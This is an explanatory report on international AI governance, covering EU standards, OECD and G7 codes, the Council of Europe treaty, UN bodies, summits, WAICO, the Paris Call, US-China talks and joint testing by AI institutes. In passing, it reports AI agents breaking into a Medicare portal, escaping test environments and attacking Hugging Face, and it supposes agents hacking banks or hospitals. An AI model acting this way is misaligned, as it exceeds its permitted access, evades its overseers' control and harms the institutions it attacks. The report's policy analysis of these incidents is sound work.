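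AI rules can also spread less visibly, through technical standards. In 2023, ISO and IEC, two international bodies that write voluntary standards, published one for managing AI in organisations. A company in Kenya can adopt it without a new Kenyan law, and a large customer can demand it in a contract. In the EU, a high-risk system that follows an officially approved "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Companies don't have to use the standard, but doing so is usually easier than proving compliance another way.

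European standards bodies work closely with international ones, so influence runs both ways. The Brookings analysis predicted that foreign companies and governments would help shape the standards European regulators would use. The EU can therefore spread a requirement to test AI systems, while engineers from American or Chinese companies help decide what those tests involve.

Standards spread slowly, though, and they are least developed for the most powerful models. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested a harmonised standard for general-purpose models. Companies use the EU's code of practice instead, but following it doesn't give them a presumption of compliance.

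### The most dangerous systems

The Brussels effect could reduce some of the pressure to race. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, racing never left a country more than 2 better off than holding back. If racing also cost it European sales worth more than 2, holding back would be better whatever the rival did. The two rivals wouldn't need to trust each other, because each would hold back to protect its own sales in Europe.

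For that to work, the EU would have to forbid the dangerous conduct, detect it and be willing to shut out companies from both countries. The Act mostly requires developers to assess and reduce risks, and doesn't limit how fast they can advance. A government would also be unlikely to give up superintelligence to keep European sales if it expected it to bring decisive military power.

Market access gives the EU no leverage over a developer that doesn't want European customers. A military laboratory falls outside the Act, and so might a company that keeps its best model for its own use, like the one in the Medicare breach. Their systems could be among the most dangerous. Keeping dangerous model weights private is also a weakest-link problem, so a rule that 95% of companies follow may not be enough.

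Diffusion can get companies that sell worldwide to take ordinary precautions, such as testing their models, keeping records and preparing for incidents, years before governments agree on a treaty. It is less useful for limiting secret or military development, because those limits need the consent of the states that control it. The EU can also change its rules without the agreement of people elsewhere who hoped to be protected by them, as it did when it postponed the high-risk rules by up to 16 months.

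## What have governments agreed together on AI?

Kenya had no say when the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI, but it takes part in agreements between governments. It signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023 and helped found the Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026. Two months later its president, William Ruto, backed a Finnish and Norwegian appeal for control of the most capable models. None of these lets a Kenyan official inspect a foreign model or make a company fix one.

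### Principles and codes

In May 2019, the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted the first AI principles agreed by governments. It revised them in 2024, when they had 47 adherents, including the EU and non-members such as Brazil, Egypt and Saudi Arabia. Five principles are for whoever builds or runs an AI system, and cover areas such as fairness, transparency and accountability. Another five recommend policies to governments, such as paying for research. In the revision, the OECD also called for ways to override, repair or retire a system that risks doing undue harm.

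Nobody can enforce the OECD's AI principles. The OECD collects national AI policies so that governments can compare them, and it tracks AI incidents through news reports. Its most useful contribution may be its definition of an AI system. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI treaty use much the same wording, which makes it easier to tell whether a product falls under both.

In 2023, the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, agreed on the Hiroshima code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. It lists eleven actions, including testing models before release, watching for misuse afterwards and protecting model weights from theft.

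The OECD's reporting framework of February 2025 is based on this code. Companies answer a common set of questions about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI but no Chinese developer. The small number matters less than which organisations take part, because few build frontier models. The lack of auditing is a bigger weakness, because a developer that had skipped a test could answer by describing its testing policy.

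The G7 updated the framework in May 2026. AI executives joined the leaders for a working lunch at their summit in Évian the next month, but the leaders' texts never mentioned the Hiroshima process, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The leaders reached more agreement on protecting children, including coordinated measures against AI-generated sexual abuse material.

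### A treaty with large exemptions

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has gone further by drafting a legally binding treaty, the Framework Convention on AI. It opened the treaty for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join, and the signatories include the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain and the EU.

Countries that ratify the convention must ensure that their public authorities use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have to assess and reduce risks, provide independent oversight and give people a way to challenge serious violations. They must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. A conference of the parties oversees the treaty, and each country reports to it within two years of joining and regularly after that.

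The treaty's rules apply automatically only to public authorities and companies working for them. If Norway's tax office hired Heron's maker to screen tax returns, the treaty would cover the work. If a Norwegian bank used Heron to screen loan applicants, Norway could either apply the rules or deal with the risk by other means, but it would have to declare its choice. The United States was among the countries that wanted this flexibility.

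Governments also do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect national security, although they must still follow other human rights law in those activities. The convention does not cover national defence at all. It mostly exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights. The convention would not have applied automatically to OpenAI's agent in the Medicare breach, even if both countries had ratified it.

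The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. Too few had ratified it by late 2025. Signing the treaty does not bind a country to its rules, so the Biden administration's signature commits the United States to very little.

### The UN's panel and dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI, both limited to civilian uses. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all five UN regions, whom the Assembly appointed in February 2026 over American objections. Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa lead the panel. It can assess evidence but cannot require companies to provide it.

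The panel's first report came out in July 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, it found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The panel's leaders chose not to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The panel has since published shorter briefs. One describes how OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

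The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and was open to all 193 UN members. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* gives delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 170 countries and 4,200 people. By either count, many more countries attended than went to the Paris summit the year before.

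UN Secretary-General António Guterres later said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never taken part in any discussion on AI. His claim is hard to take literally, since all of UNESCO's members had adopted its recommendation on AI ethics. But most countries don't belong to the G7 or the OECD. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) calls the Dialogue a rare opportunity while other avenues for cooperation are shrinking.

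The Dialogue's main product so far is an 18-page summary, which its co-chairs from El Salvador and Estonia released on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the points on which the co-chairs saw agreement emerging. One is that AI holds great promise but carries risks. Another is that gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries can develop and govern it. Hardly any government would dispute either point, and neither requires developers to do anything.

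Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out that including everyone gives the forum its legitimacy but also makes it hard to agree on more than the lowest common denominator. The Dialogue's second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, is supposed to work towards common understandings on priority areas. The Dialogue has no mandate to meet after that, so the scientific panel that advises it, which has a three-year mandate, may continue after the Dialogue has ended.

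### Summits from Bletchley to Bridgetown

A separate series of summits began at Bletchley Park in November 2023, with fewer countries and a narrower subject. There, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The summit also commissioned what became the *International AI Safety Report*.

In Seoul six months later, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risk, meaning levels of capability that would be too dangerous without safeguards. China attended but did not sign. The signatories wanted proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but that summit produced no common thresholds, and its statement dealt mainly with access, openness and sustainability. Other results of the Seoul summit lasted longer, including safety promises from 16 companies and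 a network of national testing institutes.

About 90 countries and organisations endorsed the declaration of the Delhi summit in February 2026. They included China, as well as the United States and Britain, which had both refused to sign in Paris. The declaration is voluntary and mostly concerns spreading the benefits of AI. Between Bletchley and Delhi, the number of signatories roughly tripled, while the statements included less about severe risks. Less demanding statements are easier to sign, but each host also chose its own themes, so wider membership may not have caused the change.

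Severe risks returned to the centre on 23 November 2026, when the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, outside the Bletchley series. Guterres asked UN members to negotiate a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists what it would contain:

- shared safety measures, safeguards and standards
- common approaches to testing
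- basic transparency requirements
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- support for countries that need help to apply all this

Guterres wants the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Only the member states can negotiate it, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to press them to meet the deadline.

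The summit also issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. It urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in the AI capacity of the Global South, a loose term for developing countries. Participants proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips used for most AI, to give every country a basic level of computing power.

### The Shanghai organisation

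The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the newest intergovernmental body on AI. China proposed it in 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). The signatories include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, Kenya and South Africa, but no G7 country.

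More countries joined soon afterwards. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese technical standards, lists 37 members. Sixteen are in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that these countries contain nearly half of the world's population, but national population figures add up to about 40%, because India is not a member.

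WAICO's founding agreement is a treaty that sets up the organisation but does not set safety rules for AI models. It describes WAICO's aim as steering AI in a beneficial, safe and fair direction through international cooperation. A Council of members will take decisions and a Secretariat will carry them out. The Council can create working groups and admit observers.

According to SESEC, WAICO has three priorities: building members' capacity through training, joint research and shared technology; matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it; and supporting the UN's work. China has a clear commercial interest in the matching because it has far more AI to supply than any other member. Kenya could still benefit, since it might get a cheaper model or trained engineers. But SESEC leaves open whether members will help shape WAICO's standards or just adopt Chinese ones.

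SESEC also links WAICO with the World Data Organization in Beijing, describing Beijing as the hub for data governance and Shanghai as the hub for AI development and cooperation. If the two bodies promoted compatible standards, a member that adopted the data standards would find it easier to use AI systems built to WAICO's standards. WAICO's charter stresses respect for national sovereignty, but members could still come to depend on suppliers that follow those standards.

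China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first of 38 founding members to ratify it and that WAICO was still preparing to become fully operational. WAICO therefore has no record to judge yet.

Membership does not divide countries neatly into two camps. In June 2026, Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. It signed the WAICO agreement in July, and in September its president backed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal.

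### The Paris Call and the Nordic appeal

On 9 November 2026 France brought together about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, to discuss the safety of advanced AI. Six countries and ten companies signed the resulting Paris Call that day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the countries as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

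Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, also lists Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone as signers. Two weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

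Signatory developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build ways to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. The shutdown promise therefore covers work inside a laboratory, which the EU's AI Act may not cover. Developers make a weaker promise on outside testing, which they will support only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

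Governments that sign commit to offering whistleblowers confidential channels. All signers agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, and they support rapid alerts about dangerous incidents. They also agree to explore whether a new mechanism for sharing incident reports would help, but don't commit to creating one.

The Paris Call sets no common limits on risk. It also sets no deadlines, so OpenAI would miss none if it reported another breach as slowly as it reported the Medicare one. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call lacked teeth. The Dutch government's copy lists verification among the matters that need immediate results, while the Canadian copy from the day before does not. Neither makes anyone responsible for verification.

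*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a Finnish and Norwegian appeal, is more ambitious but commits nobody to anything. Its 22 signers come from 20 countries and the European Commission. They want mandatory testing before release and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, make verification possible and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

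Germany, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa are among the countries behind the appeal. The United States and China are not, so most of the governments that want thresholds do not have developers who could soon cross them.

### What governments want

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the UN General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022. The speakers disagreed about whether the world needs common rules and whether safety or access should come first.

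The United States opposes global governance of AI. When the Security Council discussed frontier AI on 23 September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In Geneva in July, another White House adviser stressed adoption, economic growth and liberty. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) summarises the American argument in Geneva as a warning that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs.

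Washington has other reasons to prefer smaller groups. A universal body would give rivals of the United States a say over American technology, and American companies might follow the rules while a rival secretly broke them. The United States has signed agreements about trade and supplies, such as Pax Silica, which had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026, including the EU. Another 34 countries joined the United States in a statement in favour of AI growth. Neither sets safety standards for models.

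China supports global governance through the UN but puts development first. Its 2025 plan, reproduced in Digital Watch's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes AI as an "international public good". In Geneva, Chinese officials presented the country's cheap open-source models as a way to narrow global inequality. President Xi Jinping described WAICO as a response to the Global South's call (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)).

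This approach offers poorer countries something useful and helps Chinese developers find users. It requires little of China in return, since none of WAICO's priorities would slow a Chinese developer or open its models to foreign inspectors.

The EU told the Dialogue in Geneva that governments needed a credible, independent scientific basis for their decisions and warned against a race to the bottom. European leaders are more willing than Washington to create new institutions. The president of the European Commission signed the Nordic appeal, and Macron wants companies to accept the Paris Call's principles as a condition of access to markets. That would pressure companies to follow a voluntary text, much as the Brussels effect pressures them to follow EU rules. But the EU has just postponed its own rules for high-risk AI, so it may hesitate to shut companies out for ignoring a declaration.

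Many developing countries ask first for help building AI capacity. The UN received over 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva meeting. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Guterres has proposed a global fund to pay for capacity-building.

The two aims overlap. A November brief from the UN's scientific panel found that models work worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. To find such faults in Swahili, Kenya would need trained testers and some computing power of its own. But that computing power could be used to train a new model instead, and a government that has to choose may prefer that to testing.

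Small states also want some control over what they buy. At Bridgetown, the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, agreed that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. She also wants governments to have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and said this had to be a condition of sale. Such a switch would work only for hosted models. Barbados may be too small a market to get those terms alone, so it would do better to negotiate alongside other buyers.

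Mottley complained that small states often have no chance to shape the rules that affect them. Guterres told the Shanghai conference that every nation needs a seat at the table, but the UN does not give small states an equal vote on binding decisions. Barbados has the same vote as the United States in the General Assembly, but the Assembly's resolutions on AI are not binding. The Security Council can bind every UN member, but it has only 15 seats, and the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

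### What no agreement covers

The agreements are strongest on principles and gathering evidence. Several promise better testing and faster warnings, but the agreements do much less to limit what a developer may build or release. A country could allow its companies to publish the weights of a model that could help people make biological weapons without breaking any of these agreements. The Paris Call acknowledges the danger of people removing safeguards from downloadable models, but it sets no threshold for when a developer should keep the weights private.

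Governments have largely left military AI to separate talks. They have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still calling for a ban in November 2026.

In the table below, "promised" means signers have committed to a function but have not yet set up the means to carry it out, and a dash means the instrument doesn't cover that function. The summits column includes Bridgetown.

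| Function | OECD and G7 | Council of Europe | UN panel and Dialogue | Summits | Paris Call | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State shared principles | Yes | Yes | Co-chairs' summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assess the science | Some | – | Yes | Safety report | – | – |
| Compare tests of models | – | – | – | Network of institutes | Promised | – |
| Publish companies' accounts of their safety work | Yes, voluntary | – | – | Promised in Seoul | Promised | – |
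| Warn other governments of incidents | News monitoring only | – | – | Proposed | Promised | – |
| Provide training or computing power | – | – | Fund proposed | Chip pools proposed | – | Planned |
| Bind governments' own use of AI | – | Yes, if they ratify | – | – | – | – |
| Compensate people harmed by foreign AI | – | – | – | – | Need for clear liability recognised | – |
| Set a common limit on dangerous models | – | – | – | Planned in Seoul, never agreed | – | – |
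| Send international inspectors to developers | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Penalise a developer or state for a breach | – | – | – | – | – | – |

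## How far have the United States and China cooperated on AI safety?

A common limit on dangerous models would achieve little without the United States and China, which together have about 90% of the computing power in the UN panel's list of the largest AI supercomputers. Chinese developers also publish the weights of almost all their models, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). A safeguard that only American companies adopt may therefore work only until a Chinese company releases a comparable model. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes shock in Silicon Valley at how close Kimi K3, a downloadable Chinese model, came to the best American models.

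Some Chinese analysts think only the United States and China can lead the rest of the world to effective rules. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations made that argument in May 2026, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. But the two countries can't do everything themselves, since some measures, such as better security at biological laboratories, would be needed worldwide.

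### Geneva and Lima

The American and Chinese governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the meeting as "setting up the table" and says it produced no concrete results.

Accounts differ on why the Geneva talks stalled. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that the talks lacked technical expertise and that neither government had assigned them to a body able to test frontier models. On Singer's account, China mainly needed to send different people, while on the Asia Society's, both governments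 need stronger institutions before talks can achieve much.

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that this was not a formal agreement and that neither side's restraint depended on the other's. The governments had negotiated only when and where to announce the policy.

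The statement probably changed neither country's nuclear plans. It could still reduce fear, because a government that suspects its rival of letting a machine launch missiles has more reason to prepare for a sudden attack. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants to extend the statement to Britain, France and Russia and add detailed rules for AI in nuclear command systems. Sun thinks a total ban on AI in those systems is unrealistic.

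### Three summits in 2026

The Geneva talks lapsed when the American administration changed. Interest revived after Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model publicly. The company shared the model with selected organisations so they could repair their systems. None of them was Chinese, and Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

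Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials first suspected hype or a pretext for shutting China out, but then began to worry that American companies would have powerful hacking tools while Chinese networks remained exposed.

Xi and President Donald Trump agreed to start a dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in mid-May. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, expected talks within four to eight weeks. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI about eighteen weeks after the Beijing meeting, during trade talks in New York on 20 September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

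Later that week, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments announced an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. They also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, as ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports. Each side had recently suspected that calls for caution helped the other side. Trump had called fears about human extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China, and Chinese state-backed media had accused Anthropic's chief executive of fearmongering to help the United States.

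Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump repeated the American objection to global AI rules, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

### What each side says it agreed

The US and Chinese statements from September are nearly identical. In both, the governments promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up a channel for incidents. But the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) calls the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls them an "AI Dialogue".

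The White House said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", as Berkowitz reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Beijing's statement the next day still used "AI". In Beijing's account of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump uses "super intelligence" but Xi speaks of AI.

The difference doesn't matter while American policy uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. But if a later administration used the term in its older sense of AI far beyond human ability, the American text might not cover an ordinary AI agent that broke into a bank. A shared definition would keep such agents covered.

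| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use them | The same |
| Plan for a dialogue, May 2026 | Bessent spoke of keeping powerful models from non-state actors | Formal announcement, with no agenda |
| Next session, announced in September 2026 | "By November" | "In November" |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
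| Testing before release | Bessent expected an exchange of best practices | Not listed in the public summary |
| Military decisions, November 2026 | Bessent said the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved | Xi called generally for human control of AI |

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the agreement covered only "major military actions". A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles might break the broader rule but not the narrower one. Even the broader rule doesn't specify how much involvement is enough, since an officer who approves a target after two seconds is still involved.

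Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that China's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism and that neither side has explained how the military commitment would work. The 2024 nuclear statement covers much less but is better established because both presidents affirmed it.

### An alert channel without public rules

Bessent says the channel will let either government quickly warn the other of a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements didn't explain which incidents count, who would staff the channel or what either side must do after a warning.

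If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network, much as OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal, but without hurting anybody, American officials would have to decide whether to disclose it unless there was a reporting threshold. A low threshold might reveal weaknesses to a rival, but if it were too high, the warning might not come until patients were in danger.

Whoever received the alert would need to understand the model and have the authority to act. Asia Society finds that the expertise and the authority usually belong to different people. In Washington, Bessent's small staff would have to coordinate many agencies, and the main civilian testing centre can't control a model's release. Beijing has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks.

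It is also unclear what the two governments would do next. The United States might have to make the company stop the agent and disclose what the agent had taken, and China might have to delay any retaliation while it checked. The channel also depends on companies promptly telling their own governments, which would then pass on the warning.

A delayed warning can make an accident look like an attack. Suppose Chinese officials find an American AI agent in a power company's network and put the chance of a deliberate attack at 30%. They expect Washington to send a prompt warning after 90% of accidents, but also to send a false one to disguise 20% of attacks. By Bayes' rule, a warning lowers their estimate to about 9%, while silence raises it to about 77%. A channel that China trusts therefore makes silence more alarming, even if Washington is silent only because the company hasn't noticed the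 accident.

Xiao recommends starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and building a fuller crisis system later. Naming contacts would solve part of the staffing problem, but they would still need to know when to call.

### Hotlines and incidents at sea

Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. That hotline, set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, was a teleprinter link. During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, the United States used it to explain that American aircraft were flying to help a damaged American ship, not to join the fighting. The United States could use an AI channel in the same way, to tell China that an intrusion was an accident.

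The hotline had no rules on which events required a message. A separate agreement in 1971 required each side to report immediately any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The side that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless. The AI channel has no publicly known equivalent of either the reporting threshold or the duty to act.

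The 1972 incidents-at-sea agreement went further by regulating everyday behaviour. It barred American and Soviet crews from simulating attacks by aiming weapons at each other's ships, and the two navies met regularly to discuss complaints. Similar rules might forbid testing AI agents against the other country's hospitals or power grids. But a captain can usually identify a nearby warship, whereas investigators may struggle to trace an AI agent, especially one that runs on a downloaded model. Most AI developers are also private companies, which do not take orders from governments the way navies do.

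In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren prefer to model AI talks on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the U.S. and Chinese armed forces meet to discuss safety at sea. In the proposed AI version, the two countries would define incidents, share information, set procedures for warnings and review each incident afterwards. They argue that such talks can last if they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides.

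The maritime talks have a mixed record. China suspended them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed only in 2024. In February 2023, China's defence minister also declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. An AI channel could fail in the same way during a crisis.

### Chip controls

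Since October 2022, American export controls have required companies to get a licence to export certain advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The controls also apply to many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, so they affect TSMC's factories in Taiwan.

In November 2026, the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again. The new measures also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies could rent computing power without importing hardware.

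The controls may have given the United States leverage. Chinese delegates in Geneva had wanted them lifted, so the prospect of relief may have given Beijing a reason to talk. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, favours tighter controls to preserve the largest possible American lead. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as saying that even escalation would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety".

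The timing gives this interpretation little support, because the controls remained in place throughout the two years without talks and Washington had eased some of them before the May summit. Alarm about Mythos better explains why the talks restarted. The controls also give the United States leverage only if China wants what is being withheld. Bessent acknowledged that China had ordered few H200s, and Lee reports that Beijing had slowed purchases for fear of dependence, although Chinese AI companies wanted the chips.

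Others think the controls keep the talks shallow. Xiao argues that Washington can't easily discuss shared risks while treating Chinese AI as a strategic threat. In September, Xiao had advised both governments to avoid new restrictions just before a dialogue. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society warns in DigiChina's forum that each control invites retaliation. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times expect more controls to push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency, which would weaken future American leverage.

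Washington's new chip controls didn't stop the Shenzhen meeting, and they don't explain why China had published no detailed agenda in May or September. Distrust over chips may still limit what each side reveals, particularly about its best models. But the talks would have lacked clear rules and qualified counterparts even without the new controls.

### Narrow talks, without a trade in chips

Singer rejects any "chips for safety" deal, in which the United States would ease chip export controls in return for stronger Chinese safety commitments. MacCarthy and Schonander also oppose trading chips for limits on China's open-source models. Such a trade would be hard to reverse, because China could abandon its promise and keep using the chips for years. Renting computing power to China would be easier to stop, but the United States has just restricted this.

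MacCarthy and Schonander want specialists to exchange methods for a few technical problems, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and failures in critical infrastructure. Each country would improve its own safeguards without waiting for the other to make concessions. Singer thinks this is more realistic now than in 2024, partly because Shanghai AI Lab has developed tests for extreme risks and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the lab's results resembled his company's. Singer would still keep some things secret, including prompts that extract sensitive data and specialist biological knowledge.

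This approach is weak because it restrains nobody. Sharing tests can help two governments that both want safer models, but they will still be tempted to race if each would gain by releasing a dangerous model first. McGuire wants limits on both countries' AI, though they would be modest for the United States. Triolo suggests that the two countries agree on red lines for matters such as cyber operations and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander would wait to set red lines until the two sides have built more trust.

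Chinese experts also tend to favour limited agreements. Xiao proposes lists of critical infrastructure that AI-enabled cyber operations should not target, and criticises Beijing for leaving others to define the public agenda. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanging incident reports and testing methods if the exchange is reciprocal. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Cai thinks China would refuse to be "folded passively" into a risk assessment system that the United States defined alone. A common test would therefore need both Chinese and American authors, and both countries would need specialists who could reproduce the results.

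## What has joint testing by national AI institutes achieved?

Even friendly governments can struggle to reproduce one another's test results. In autumn 2024, testers in the United States, Britain and Singapore gave the same kind of school maths problems to Meta's downloadable model Llama 3.1 405B. Singapore's first result was 89.9%, and the American result was 96.4%. The teams had to share their code and read the model's answers together to find out why the results differed.

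Staff from AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI models, ran a joint test as a pilot for an international network of these institutes. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

### Ten members and a new name

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes grew out of a statement of intent from the Seoul summit in May 2024, according to its *Mission statement* (2024). Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, which was the first chair. Governments and charities promised more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, a fact sheet from NIST, the American standards agency.

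China and India, which have more than a third of the world's people, are not members of the network. No country in Latin America or the Middle East is a member either, and Kenya is the only member from Africa. The network can still test Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, but no Chinese institute helps to design the tests or checks the results.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to a renewed focus on the science of testing. The headline of MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) drew attention to the missing word. The American and British institutes had already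 dropped it from their own names, becoming the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the AI Security Institute. The new name suits the US government, but the official explanation doesn't show whether American pressure led to the change.

Britain now coordinates the network. The United States remains a member, and CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says CAISI takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". That American aim makes China unlikely to join.

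### Three joint exercises

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore and Japan (languages); Britain (hacking) | Singapore (fraud and data leaks); Britain (hacking) |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 for languages; Mistral Large for hacking | Two for fraud and leaks, two for hacking, all unnamed |
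| Languages | English, plus one test in 14 languages | Ten; some hacking tasks also in Korean or Japanese | Nine for fraud and leaks |
| Size | Three public tests | Over 6,000 newly translated prompts; 130,800 hacking attempts | 156 fraud and leak tasks per language; 119 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each in the basic set-up |
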